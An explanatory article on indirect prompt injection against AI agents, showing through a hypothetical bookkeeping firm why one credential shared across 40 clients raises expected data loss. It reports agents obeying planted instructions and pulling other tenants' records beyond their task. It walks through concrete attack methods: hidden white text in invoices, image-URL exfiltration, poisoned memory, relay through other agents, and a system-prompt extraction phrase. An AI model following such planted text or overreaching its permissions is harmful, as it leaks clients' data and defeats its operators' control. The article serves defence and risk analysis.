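# Prompt injection through client content, and the risk of giving an AI agent one credential for many clients

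## What an agent reads and what its credentials allow

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a language model. An attacker puts text where the model will read it, and the text makes the model act against the intentions of the people who built or are using the application. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks security risks, lists the attack as LLM01. It ranked the attack first again in August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). When models only answered questions, a successful injection mostly produced a bad answer. Companies have since connected models to mailboxes, ledgers and code. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) notes that the risks grow as these systems get access to more sensitive data and take on longer tasks with more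 initiative.

A firm that uses an AI agent for several clients decides whose text the agent reads and whose records it can open. The firm can change either decision without changing the other, though the two are easy to confuse because the same agent reads the text and opens the records.

### Models, tool calls and agents

A language model is a program that continues a given text, one fragment at a time. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, then trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The information it has about a particular task is in its context window, the text it can take in at one time. In an office application, the window might hold standing instructions from the application's developer (the system prompt), an employee's request, a customer's ticket and the contents of two attachments. The model receives all of this as one sequence of text,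 with no separate channel for instructions, so it can treat a sentence in an attachment as an instruction to follow.

A model alone can only produce text, so it needs tool calls to act. The developer describes functions to the model, such as one that looks up an invoice by its number. When the model's output contains a request for that function in the agreed format, ordinary software extracts the request, runs the function and adds the result to the context window for the model's next output.

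An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task it has been given, choosing the steps itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes an agent as working in a loop in which software prompts the model, processes the output (for instance by calling a function the model selected) and feeds the result into the next prompt. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, contrasts a plain model, which takes one input and returns one output, with an agent, which keeps state over many turns, plans towards a goal and changes its surroundings through its tools.

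Each round of the loop can bring in text that nobody in the firm has read. For example, an employee types one line about an unpaid invoice. The agent opens the invoice, then the email it came with, then an older thread mentioned in that email. By the time it answers, the employee's line may be a very small part of the text the model has processed.

### Credentials, scopes and tenants

A credential is a key, token or account that proves to another system what the agent may read or change. The most familiar kind is a password, but programs tend to use long random strings or service accounts, which belong to a piece of software rather than to any one employee.

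Every credential has a permission scope: the actions it allows, and the data on which it allows them. These vary independently. One key might permit reading in every ledger a firm looks after and writing in none, while another permits both in a single ledger. Everything that an agent's credentials let it read or change, taken together, is its reach. (Security writers often talk of the "blast radius", by which they mean the damage that can result.)

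In a common design, the model never handles the credential. The software around it attaches the credential to each tool call, and the system receiving the call checks that the credential is valid and covers the records involved. The check normally doesn't cover why the model made the call, so an accounting system will accept a valid request for a payroll file whether an employee asked for the file or the model followed an instruction at the bottom of a PDF.

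A tenant is one customer whose data a shared system should keep separate from other customers' data. An online accounting service may hold the books of thousands of businesses on the same machines, and each business is a tenant that sees only its own books. Outside bookkeepers, however, work in many tenants' books, with permission. From here on, "shared credential" means a single credential that opens the data of more than one client. A bookkeeping firm that uses one breaks no rule of the accounting service, and the service still keeps tenants' data separate for everyone else.

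### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. NIST defines prompt injection similarly, as an attack that exploits the way untrusted input is joined to a prompt written by a more trusted party, such as the application's designer.

In a direct injection, the user types the injected text. For example, a shopper might tell a store's chatbot to disregard its instructions and print its system prompt. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* also counts user input that triggers unexpected behaviour by accident.

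In an indirect injection, the injected text is in material that the model reads during its work. According to NIST, the attacker needs control over a resource that the model will take in, such as a web page or a document. The attacker doesn't need an account with the application and never interacts with it directly. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks an agent to answer the emails that came in overnight. One email is from an attacker, and its text misleads the model into searching the mailbox for bank statements and sending them to the attacker. The user has given the agent access to the mailbox for the task, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a password or break into any software.

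The two kinds of injection also differ in who is harmed. In direct injection, the attacker is the application's main user and usually acts against its owner. In indirect injection, the attacker is a third party, and NIST notes that the victim is in many cases the main user.

### Jailbreaking and phishing

Jailbreaking is a user's attempt to defeat the model's own rules, typically to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse to give. Security writers disagree about how it relates to prompt injection. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, wants the terms kept apart and has complained that people keep using one to mean the other (Willison, 2024). His definitions, reproduced in the blog note *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, distinguish the attacks by their target. Jailbreaking targets the safety filters inside the model, while prompt injection targets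 an application that joins trusted and untrusted text. If the application doesn't join the two, the attack isn't prompt injection.

OWASP, by contrast, treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection. Its older text, *LLM01*, gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection. An earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy also classified jailbreaking as direct prompt injection, which Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called a misclassification. The glossary in the 2025 edition puts jailbreaks under a broader heading, "direct prompting attack".

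Much of this disagreement is about classification. Blue41's *Prompt injection 101*, from a group at the university KU Leuven, treats jailbreaking as an attacker's goal and prompt injection as a method, which can serve that goal or others, such as leaking confidential data. The same attack can therefore involve both. A planted document may well use jailbreaking techniques to get its instruction past the model's training. For a firm that handles other people's records, the attacker's position seems the more useful distinction. A jailbreaker is a user, and a firm can at least know who its users are. In an indirect injection, the attacker is someone other than the user, who is an employee doing ordinary work.

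Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to hand over a password or make a payment. OpenAI compares prompt injection to phishing and calls injection a kind of social engineering aimed at AI. The comparison is fair for motive and delivery, since both arrive in ordinary correspondence, but it is less helpful as a guide to defence. A phishing message has to get past a human reader, and firms train their staff to notice an odd sender or urgent tone, but an injection only has to reach the model. SC Media's *When AI goes off-script* describes a hypothetical job applicant who hides an invisible instruction in a résumé, which leads the hiring system to report an ideal candidate. A recruiter who opened the same file would see an ordinary résumé. An injector also gains at most what the agent's credentials and tools allow, whereas a phisher gets whatever the deceived person can give away.

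### Who can write into client content

Client content is any material that reaches a firm from or about a client. The client writes some of it, but most businesses also forward a good deal that others wrote, such as a supplier's invoice or statement, a customer's complaint, or a contract from the other side's lawyer. Even a bank feed contains other people's words, because the person who makes a payment usually fills in the reference field. Strangers can add content too, since anyone who knows a support address can email it, and many ticket systems open a ticket for anyone who fills in the form.

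An honest client can pass on hostile text without knowing it. The firm may have worked with that client for ten years, and the email may really come from the client's own account. Both facts are evidence about the sender, but the firm learns very little from them about the third page of a supplier's statement that the sender attached without reading. The client's own software might even do the forwarding. NIST describes how a malicious email could instruct a model that reads it inside an email program to send similar emails to everyone in the contact list.

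In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a provider could influence a personal assistant's recommendations by writing only the content attached to its own offer. The provider could not see the user's private information, alter the facts on record about any offer, or change the assistant's instructions and permissions. In that content, it planted directions for the assistant to keep the offer in focus, connect it with whatever the assistant knew about the user, and offer help with the next steps. The researchers used GPT-5 as the assistant and tested six simulated users in each of three environments. In all 18 combinations, the users approved the provider's offer more often than they did when the content was neutral, with average gains of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in the three environments.

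The figures from this experiment don't apply to bookkeeping, because the users were themselves language models and choosing a product is very different from leaking a ledger. But a supplier who writes the text on an invoice has roughly the same access as the provider in the experiment, with control over one document and no view of anything else.

### A firm with 40 clients

A hypothetical firm does support and bookkeeping for 40 small businesses. For each, it keeps a ledger, invoices, payroll records, bank details and past tickets. The firm's agent reads incoming tickets and files, looks up records and drafts replies. It can read the records but not change them. Every ticket starts a new run with an empty context window.

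In a typical ticket, client 17, a garden centre, writes that its pot supplier is chasing payment for March and attaches the supplier's statement. The agent reads the ticket and the statement, calls the lookup function for the garden centre's ledger and finds that the payment went out on 28 March. It drafts a reply with the date and the amount, which an employee reviews and sends. The reply is an exit route, an action through which data can leave the firm or reach the wrong client.

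Many people can put text in front of this agent. If each client deals with, say, 100 customers and suppliers, 4,000 outside parties can write something that ends up in a ticket, not counting strangers who email the support address.

*Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) describes a checklist from Meta that covers three properties of an agent: whether it can process untrustworthy inputs, whether it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and whether it can change anything or communicate with the outside. Meta advises that an agent with all three in one session should not run without supervision, such as a person's approval. The bookkeeping agent reads untrusted text and private records, and its drafts become outside communication once somebody sends them. The employee who checks the drafts provides the supervision, but she may read them less closely on a busy day.

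The firm can arrange the agent's credentials in two ways. In the first, the agent has a single service account, which all 40 clients have authorised to access their books. The model supplies a client number to the lookup function. The system prompt tells it to use the number of the client who sent the ticket, which is 17 for the garden centre, but the accounting system will return records for any number from 1 to 40. Staff have only one credential to manage, and an employee who wants to know which clients still owe receipts for March can have the agent check all the books in a single run.

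In the second version, the firm holds 40 credentials, each opening one client's records. Before the agent starts, ordinary software works out which client the ticket belongs to and attaches that client's credential to every tool call in the run. If the model fills in 18 while working on the garden centre's ticket, the accounting system returns an error. The firm has to issue and renew 40 credentials, cancel them when clients leave, and maintain the step that matches tickets to clients. The question about March receipts now takes 40 runs and another program to combine the answers. The model, the tools, the incoming tickets and the employee who checks the drafts are the same as in the first version.

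## How hidden text redirects an agent

Whether the bookkeeping firm's agent follows text planted in the supplier's statement depends on how the model processes what it reads. Using 40 credentials instead of one limits what the planted text can achieve, but doesn't affect whether the model follows it.

### From a supplier's statement to an outgoing email

Suppose the pot supplier wants to know what the garden centre pays the supplier's competitors. Someone at the company adds a paragraph to the statement in white text on the white page, worded as a note on reconciling accounts. According to the note, a complete answer lists the past year's purchases from all suppliers and is copied to a certain email address. The supplier doesn't need to know that the bookkeeping firm uses an agent.

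The hidden note has no effect until the garden centre sends its ticket about the March payment, with the statement attached. The agent opens the attachment to get the invoice number. The software that extracts the text ignores the colour of the letters, so the note looks like the rest of the statement in the output. The note then enters the context window, which also holds the system prompt and the client's question.

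The model generates its next output from everything in the context window. If it treats the note as part of the job, it will request the garden centre's purchase records as well as the March payment. The accounting system confirms that the credential covers this client and returns both. The agent then drafts a reply with the payment date, a list of purchases and one extra recipient. An employee who checks only the date and the amount will send it, and the purchase records will go out through the same channel as every other reply.

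The attack can fail at several points, including at the model. Willison (2025) notes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that language models don't do exactly the same thing every time, so the agent might ignore the note in one run and follow it in the next. But the supplier can print the note on every statement it sends, which gives the attack more chances to work.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced this indirect form of the attack in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), when most work assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They built working examples against both real products and test applications. They compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's program, and noted that an attacker may only need to supply a goal because the model can work out the steps. The pot supplier doesn't need to know what the firm's lookup function is called or how the ledger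 is laid out, since the agent already has that information.

A support desk gives an attacker an even shorter path. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, a security company's account of its own test systems, describes an attack in which the planted text arrived as a ticket and the data left in a reply that the customer could read. The attacker didn't write the agent's standing instructions, which were to read the next ticket, understand the issue and respond in the comments.

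### One stream of tokens

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are fragments of text, often a word or part of one. At each step it estimates the probability of the next token given all the earlier ones, $p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$. The tokens $x_1$ to $x_t$ include the firm's system prompt, the client's question and the supplier's note, and the expression does not separate instructions from material to be read.

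Developers try to add the missing distinction with role tags, which are markers that software places around each part of the stream to label it as system prompt, user message, tool output and so on. They train the model to give the system prompt the most authority and to use tool output as information without obeying it. The supplier's statement arrives as tool output, so a model that kept track of the tags would read the note and carry on with the ticket.

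In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models use role tags to keep track of where text comes from. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role tags and recorded the model's internal activity at each token. They trained a simple classifier, or probe, to identify the tag from these recordings. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then applied it to real conversations in which they had wrapped the user's messages in tags for tool output. If the model's internal representation of roles followed the tags, the probe should have classified nearly all of this text as tool output. Instead, across four models, it gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user, and at most 20% that it came from a tool.

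So the models were inferring who was speaking largely from how the text sounded. Simply stating that the following words came from the user also made those words register more strongly as user text, and the more strongly a planted command registered that way, the more often the agent carried it out. Tokens later in the stream registered less as part of the system prompt, whatever their tags, which is a problem for a firm that keeps adding warnings to the end of a long system prompt. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the largest commercial systems may not represent speakers in the same way.

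A model can refuse a planted instruction without knowing where it came from, because the instruction resembles a familiar attack. Ye and colleagues think today's defences mostly work this way, rather than by recognising the source of a text. These defences may therefore miss a planted note about reconciling a supplier account, which doesn't resemble the attacks seen in training as closely as a request to send a password file to an unknown address.

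Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, found a pattern that fits this explanation. They gave a test agent a dummy secret and instructions to protect it. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, ignored open requests to leak the secret but often complied when the page presented it as a routine value that the task required. The results changed little when they deleted the confidentiality rule. They concluded that the model had read the planted instruction as part of its task specification, rather than being talked out of a refusal. No secret leaked in their trials on the ChatGPT product. They could not tell why, but something in or around a finished product can evidently offset at least part of the weakness.

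### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Prompt injection got its name on 12 September 2022. Riley Goodside had just posted experiments in which he asked the model GPT-3 to translate a sentence that contained an instruction to output something else. GPT-3 followed that instruction, and did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security flaw and named it after SQL injection, because developers created both vulnerabilities by pasting a stranger's text into their own instructions.

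Programs send commands to many databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program takes the name that a visitor types into a web form and pastes it between two quotation marks inside a command. If the visitor types a quotation mark, the name ends early and the database runs whatever follows as a further command. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with an empty slot and supplies the name separately, so the database treats anything the visitor types as a value and the command stays the same.

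Willison hoped for the same arrangement in language models, with one input for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already accepted the two separately and still followed instructions planted in the data field. Four days later, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023 he had added a note to his first post saying that separate inputs looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on current models.

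In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on computer security, called it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, had noticed that security professionals who knew SQL injection well tended to assume prompt injection was the same kind of problem. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he explains that a database engine carries out instructions and stores or uses data, so a parameterised query enforces a distinction that already exists. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such built-in distinction, so developers try to add one by training the model to prioritise instructions or by marking which passages are data. He considers it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate the attack. He advises treating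 the model as a confusable deputy (a privileged program that others can trick into acting for them), reducing the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do, and reconsidering whether to use a model at all where the remaining risk is intolerable.

David C also notes that people first described SQL injection in the 1990s, that the attacks peaked around 2010, and that it took a decade of breaches before safer defaults made them rare on websites. He fears a similar wave as companies build models into most of their software. This wave may be even worse, since web developers in 2010 had a remedy they could adopt.

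His argument shows that the usual design supplies no boundary, but not that a model could never acquire one, and some researchers are trying to build one in. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a given word usually gets the same list whether it stands in an instruction or in a document. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the embeddings of data by taking the numbers in pairs and rotating each pair by 90 degrees, so that $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$. This distinguishes data from instructions from the model's first layer onward. The researchers trained several small open models this way on ordinary instruction-following examples. Planted text then succeeded less often, with the average success rate falling from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark but only from 45% to 36% on another.

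That is a real improvement, and it doesn't require training against any particular attack. But the model still has to learn to use the better cue that the rotation gives it, whereas a parameterised query keeps values out of the command for every possible input. Willison says that in web security a defence that catches 95% of attacks fails, because attackers can keep trying until they find one it misses.

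The method also relies on the surrounding software to identify which text is data. This is easy for an attached statement but harder for a ticket, because the client's request for the March figures is untrusted text that the firm wants the agent to act on. If the software labels the whole ticket as data, the agent has no task, but if it labels the ticket as an instruction, anyone who can open a ticket can instruct the agent.

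### The lethal trifecta

Willison's 2025 post describes three capabilities that together let an attacker use this confusion to steal data. He calls them the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out. The bookkeeping agent has all three, because it can access the ledgers, read the tickets and send replies. Without the ledgers, there would be little to steal. If the agent read only text written by the firm's own staff, the supplier could not slip instructions into it, and if its output stayed inside the firm, the supplier could not receive the data.

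In practice, the outward channel is the hardest to identify. A picture is a less obvious channel than a reply or a forwarded email. Web pages and many emails load pictures from other servers, and a picture's address can hold an account number. If the agent writes such an address into a draft, the program that displays the draft requests the picture, and the server's owner can read the account number in the request. If the review screen loads remote pictures, this could happen before the employee has approved anything. A link can send the same data when someone clicks it.

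According to Willison, software vendors have promptly fixed almost all the cases that researchers reported in their products, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. The underlying model can remain as vulnerable to hidden instructions as before, and the fix covers only that vendor's product. A firm that connects its own mailbox, document store and web tools can recreate the full combination from parts that were each reasonably safe. Sometimes a single tool is enough. One connector to a code-hosting service could read issues filed by strangers, open private repositories and publish proposed changes.

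The trifecta tests for data theft, but an agent can do harm without leaking anything. Greshake and colleagues warned early on that planted text could make a model misreport a document to its user. For example, the pot supplier's note might contain an instruction to include a new bank account number in the reply as though the bookkeepers had confirmed it. An agent with permission to change records could also damage them without an outward channel, as TrendAI demonstrated on a test database. Meta's checklist covers this case better because it includes the power to change things alongside outside communication.

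### Where text can hide

White lettering, like that on the supplier's statement, is one of many ways to hide text. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, plus results from two other search services, for text addressed to AI systems, and confirmed 15,387 instances. About 70% were in parts of a page that a browser never displays, such as comments in the code, descriptive metadata, or the headers that a server sends ahead of the page. Most of the rest were in ordinary page elements, where the most common tricks were letters nearly the same colour as the background, text underneath another element, and text outside the visible area. A person reading the page would not have seen 87% of the instances. The search relied on known phrases, so it would have missed text with unfamiliar wording, and site owners had written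 many of the instances to keep AI crawlers away from their content. But attackers can use the same hiding places, and most have a counterpart in the files that clients send.

| Material | Who can write there | Where text can escape a human reader | Usual exit routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | Clients, their customers, and anyone who can reach a public form or support address | Long quoted histories, pasted logs, attachments, formatting that the ticket screen leaves out | A reply or comment that the sender can read |
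| Documents | The client, its suppliers, the other side in a contract, anyone who has edited the template | White or tiny letters, comments, file properties, hidden spreadsheet columns, text inside images | A summary or reply that quotes the records; a link or remote picture in the output |
| Repositories | Staff, outside contributors, authors of imported packages and, in public projects, anyone who can file an issue | Code comments, package metadata, files deep inside imported code | A proposed code change, a public comment, a web request from code the agent runs |
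| Email | Anyone who knows the address | Parts of the message that the mail program doesn't display, old quoted threads, images, attachments | A reply, a forwarded message, a remote picture |

Repositories can be the most deceptive, since a developer may review every line her colleagues write and never open the package they import.

Images can also contain malicious instructions if the model can read them, and Greshake and colleagues constructed an example. They also described encoded instructions, which a person would take for gibberish, and a two-stage method in which a short planted instruction directs the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. Anyone who inspects the original document finds only the short one.

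Converting files to plain text seems to make models more likely to follow hidden instructions. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise web pages containing planted instructions, and the models followed them in 3.9% of runs on plain text, against 1.1% on a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. They attribute this to plain text losing the signs of concealment, so that a hidden comment looks like any other sentence. Raw page code also produced low figures, but partly because it was too long for some models, which failed before answering. The snapshots rarely caused such failures, so they are the fairer comparison. Software that prepares invoices for an agent could discard text that people can't see, which would stop the white text on the supplier's statement but not an instruction in plain view.

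Injected text often works in plain view too. In TrendAI's test, the text in the ticket was visible and worded like an internal procedure. When an agent works through a queue overnight, nobody is reading along, so an attacker doesn't need to hide the text.

### Memory and handovers between agents

When the garden centre's ticket is closed, the context window disappears, including its copy of the supplier's note, but the statement containing the note stays in the ticket history. When the garden centre asks another question about pots in June, the agent looks up past tickets for background and brings the note into a new context window. The planted text therefore reaches a later run, even though the agent has no memory of its own.

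Many agents have a memory, in the form of notes that software saves from one run and loads into later ones. Greshake and colleagues described how an injection could persist by getting the model to copy it into these notes. Some early add-ons to ChatGPT saved whole conversations, including any retrieved documents, so an injection could be copied without any special effort. A saved note may also be harder to distrust than the original statement, which at least has the supplier's name at the top. The note might hold only a rule in the agent's own words, that pot purchases should be copied to a certain address. If models judge a speaker by how the text sounds, as the probes suggest, the agent could well take this for the firm's policy in a later run, although Ye and colleagues did not test memories.

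Hidden text can also redirect one agent through another. A firm might have one agent read attachments and write summaries, and another look up records and draft replies. If the summary includes the planted instruction, the drafting agent gets it from a source that its developer probably told it to rely on. Denying the reading agent access to the ledgers then offers little protection, because the drafting agent has that access. Unlike a free-text summary, an invoice number and a date leave no room for an instruction, so much depends on what the reading agent can pass on. Email can also carry the text to other companies' agents, as in NIST's contact-list example. Greshake and colleagues compared the result to a computer worm.

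A planted goal can also last through a long conversation. In another part of their experiment on personal assistants, Wang and colleagues let the simulated user object, hesitate or propose something else. The assistant could keep steering its answers toward the provider's goal, giving new reasons to suit each objection, even when the user never agreed to it. The attack didn't require sending any data out, and the assistant stayed within its permissions. Real people might lose patience sooner than simulated ones.

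The risk to the firm with 40 clients depends heavily on whether the agent keeps one memory for all clients or a separate one for each. With a shared memory, a rule picked up from the garden centre's ticket is still in the agent's context window when it opens client 18's ticket, even if the software has correctly attached client 18's credential.

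## Why one credential for many clients increases the expected loss

If the bookkeeping firm's agent uses one service account for all 40 clients, text on a garden centre's statement can cause the agent to open a plumber's payroll. Computer scientists named this kind of failure, and a principle for limiting it, decades before AI agents existed.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can execute, and name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and stored them in its home directory, so Tymshare let it write to any file there. That directory also held the billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and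 entered it as the file for the debugging notes. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy points out that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when Tymshare added the permission. The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and its own licence over the directory, but could not specify which one it was using for a given file. His remedy was the capability. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. A capability both identifies a file and authorises its use, so the customer would have needed one for the billing file, not just the file's name, to redirect the debugging notes there.

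In the firm's single-account design, the client number plays the same role as Hardy's file name. The model supplies the number, but the authority comes from the service account, and the accounting system checks only that this account covers the client. Forty separate credentials would be closer to capabilities, because each one both identifies a ledger and authorises its use.

A language model is also a less predictable deputy than a compiler. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, note that an ordinary program's code determines which tenant it selects, so an attacker has to change the code or steal the credential to redirect it. A model's selection depends on everything in its context window, including the attacker's text, and may vary even when the input is the same. One successful injection can therefore reach every tenant the credential covers.

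They tested this on a hotel-management system. The agent had permission for three hotels and was working on one. Its lookup tool took a hotel number, which the server checked against the agent's permissions. In 41 trials, the user's message also asked for another hotel's figures, on the pretext of comparing properties. The agent requested them in 26 trials, and the server supplied them each time. The server correctly checked that the credential allowed each request, but it didn't check whether the task required it.

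Researchers define the confused deputy in different ways. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) applies the term when the agent has permission to see a record but the user doesn't, as when an employee asks an agent to list everyone's salaries. Checking the user's own permissions would prevent that, but it wouldn't help the bookkeeping firm, because the employee who opens the garden centre's ticket may well have permission to see all 40 ledgers. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) has a broader definition that fits this case better, in which injected content manipulates an agent into using its legitimate authority for the attacker's goal. *Silent Egress* (2026) likewise defines the confusion by what the user intended, not by whom the agent is working for.

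Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, all popular software for building agents. Each lets a developer limit which tools an agent can call, but none checks by default whether the specific values in a call are authorised. Unless the developer adds that check, the software treats a well-formed request for client 18 the same as one for client 17.

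### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) defined least privilege as the principle that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (page reproduced in Levchenko, *Principles*, 2017). Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit after someone misuses a privilege.

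The principle applies whatever causes the error, so it is useful against prompt injection, which nobody can reliably prevent. An agent that needs only the garden centre's ledger to answer a ticket should have access only to that ledger, whether the danger is a planted note or a model that enters 18 instead of 17.

Firms have rarely applied the principle this strictly to people. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that they settled for permissions by role because no one could issue an employee new permissions for every task. A bookkeeper who might get any client's ticket therefore has access to every client's books. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and work out the permissions when assigning the task. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to tie permissions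 to the current task rather than to an agent's lasting identity.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege is more important for agents and also harder to achieve, because agents are useful for their flexibility and developers are therefore tempted to give them many tools and credentials at the start. It says developers should limit which tools an agent can see, when it may use them, what values it may put in a call, how much data comes back, and what it can delegate to other agents. The bookkeeping firm's agent could meet most of these limits, with a single read-only lookup function and no power to delegate, and still be able to enter any client number from 1 to 40.

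### Four premises and their objections

The argument against the shared credential has four premises:

1. Any client's content may carry a planted instruction.
2. The agent sometimes obeys such an instruction.
3. The agent's credential opens every client's data.
4. The agent has an exit route.

Together, they imply that text in one client's content can leak another client's records.

**Any client's content may carry an instruction.** Some 4,000 outside parties write to the firm's clients, and the firm can't tell in advance whose content is safe, even if most suppliers aren't hostile. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* describes the threat as "still mostly theory", in the sense that the best-known examples are researchers' demonstrations. But it also cites a Google study that found 32% more malicious attempts on public web pages in February 2026 than in November 2025. How often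 attackers would target a small bookkeeping firm is very uncertain, and so are any estimates that depend on that frequency.

**The agent sometimes obeys injected instructions.** This premise has weakened as models have improved. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. In the hotel experiment, Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6 refused every blatant injection, whether styled as a system directive or hidden in a guest's note.

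Those results are good, but they apply to particular models and attacks. Baig and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the instruction in the guest's note in 9 of 18 trials. Opus 5 itself retrieved the other hotel's figures in all 18 trials where the user's message made this sound routine. That message came from the user, so it was not an injection, but the result suggests that an attacker would succeed more often by imitating ordinary work than by issuing commands.

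A firm with a high volume of tickets may also choose a cheaper model. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models in which the planted text presented a forbidden action as necessary for the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action 60% of the time on average, against 19% for the 15 flagship models. Some flagships did badly, and at least one never attempted it. The test environment blocked the actions, so these are rates of attempts, not breaches. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Unlike the pot supplier, the competitors could see the agent's whole conversation.

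**The credential gives access to every client's data.** Some firms won't issue such a credential, but broad permissions are the norm. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more permission than they needed. Agents don't correct for this themselves. In a test with 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with excessive privileges more than 30% of the time when a more limited one would have done the job.

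Broad access can also be useful. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) mentions a company whose agents made decisions from partial information when they could see too little. The bookkeeping firm might keep the shared account for this reason and instruct the agent never to open another client's books. In the hotel experiment, a similar instruction reduced the number of trials in which Opus 5 retrieved the other hotel's figures from 18 of 18 to 0 of 18. However, zero failures in 18 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of about 15%, and the agent reads the instruction in the same context window as the attacker's text. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also notes that a warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of the agent's capabilities.

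**An exit route exists.** At the bookkeeping firm, an employee reviews every draft before it goes out. She is more likely to notice a plumber's payroll in a reply to a garden centre than a few extra lines about pots, so her review is arguably a better safeguard against leaks between clients than against leaks within one client's data. It doesn't catch data that leaves before the review, such as in the address of a remote picture, and it no longer covers routine replies if the firm lets the agent send them itself.

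An agent may also be able to send data out through another agent. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* describes a test that Aaron Costello, of the security company AppOmni, ran on ServiceNow, a platform for handling support requests. He added a line to a ticket asking any AI agent that read it to email him sensitive data from someone else's ticket. The agent that processed the ticket called on other agents, which could read customer records and send email, and they carried out the request. ServiceNow told Costello that the system was working as designed, but it updated its documentation and warned customers.

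### The arithmetic for 40 clients

Let $p$ be the probability that, over a year, one client's content contains an instruction that makes the agent leak data. Assume for now that $p$ is the same for all $N$ clients and that these events are independent across clients.

The chance that a given client's content carries no working instruction is $1-p$, so the chance that all $N$ clients' content is free of them is $(1-p)^N$. With a shared credential, a single working instruction exposes everyone. The average number of clients exposed is therefore

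$$E_{\text{shared}} = N\left(1-(1-p)^N\right).$$

With separate credentials, a working instruction exposes only the client whose content carried it. Each client contributes $p$ to the average, which gives

$$E_{\text{separate}} = Np.$$

A firm could also divide its clients into groups of $k$ and use one credential for each group. The average is then $N(1-(1-p)^k)$.

Suppose one client in ten receives planted text during the year and the agent carries out one in twenty of the planted instructions, so $p$ is 0.5%. Nobody has measured these rates for a bookkeeping firm, so the figures in the table are only illustrative.

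| Design | Average clients exposed in a year | Risk to any one client | Chance that some attack works | Average clients exposed if one does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One credential for 40 clients | 7.3 | 18% | 18% | 40 |
| Five credentials, eight clients each | 1.6 | 3.9% | 18% | 8.7 |
| 40 credentials, one client each | 0.2 | 0.5% | 18% | 1.1 |

The chance that some attack works is the same in every row, because the agent reads the same content with the same model, but each successful attack exposes far more when the credential is shared. Sharing raises the garden centre's risk from 0.5%, which depends on its own correspondence, to 18%, which depends mostly on the correspondence of 39 other businesses.

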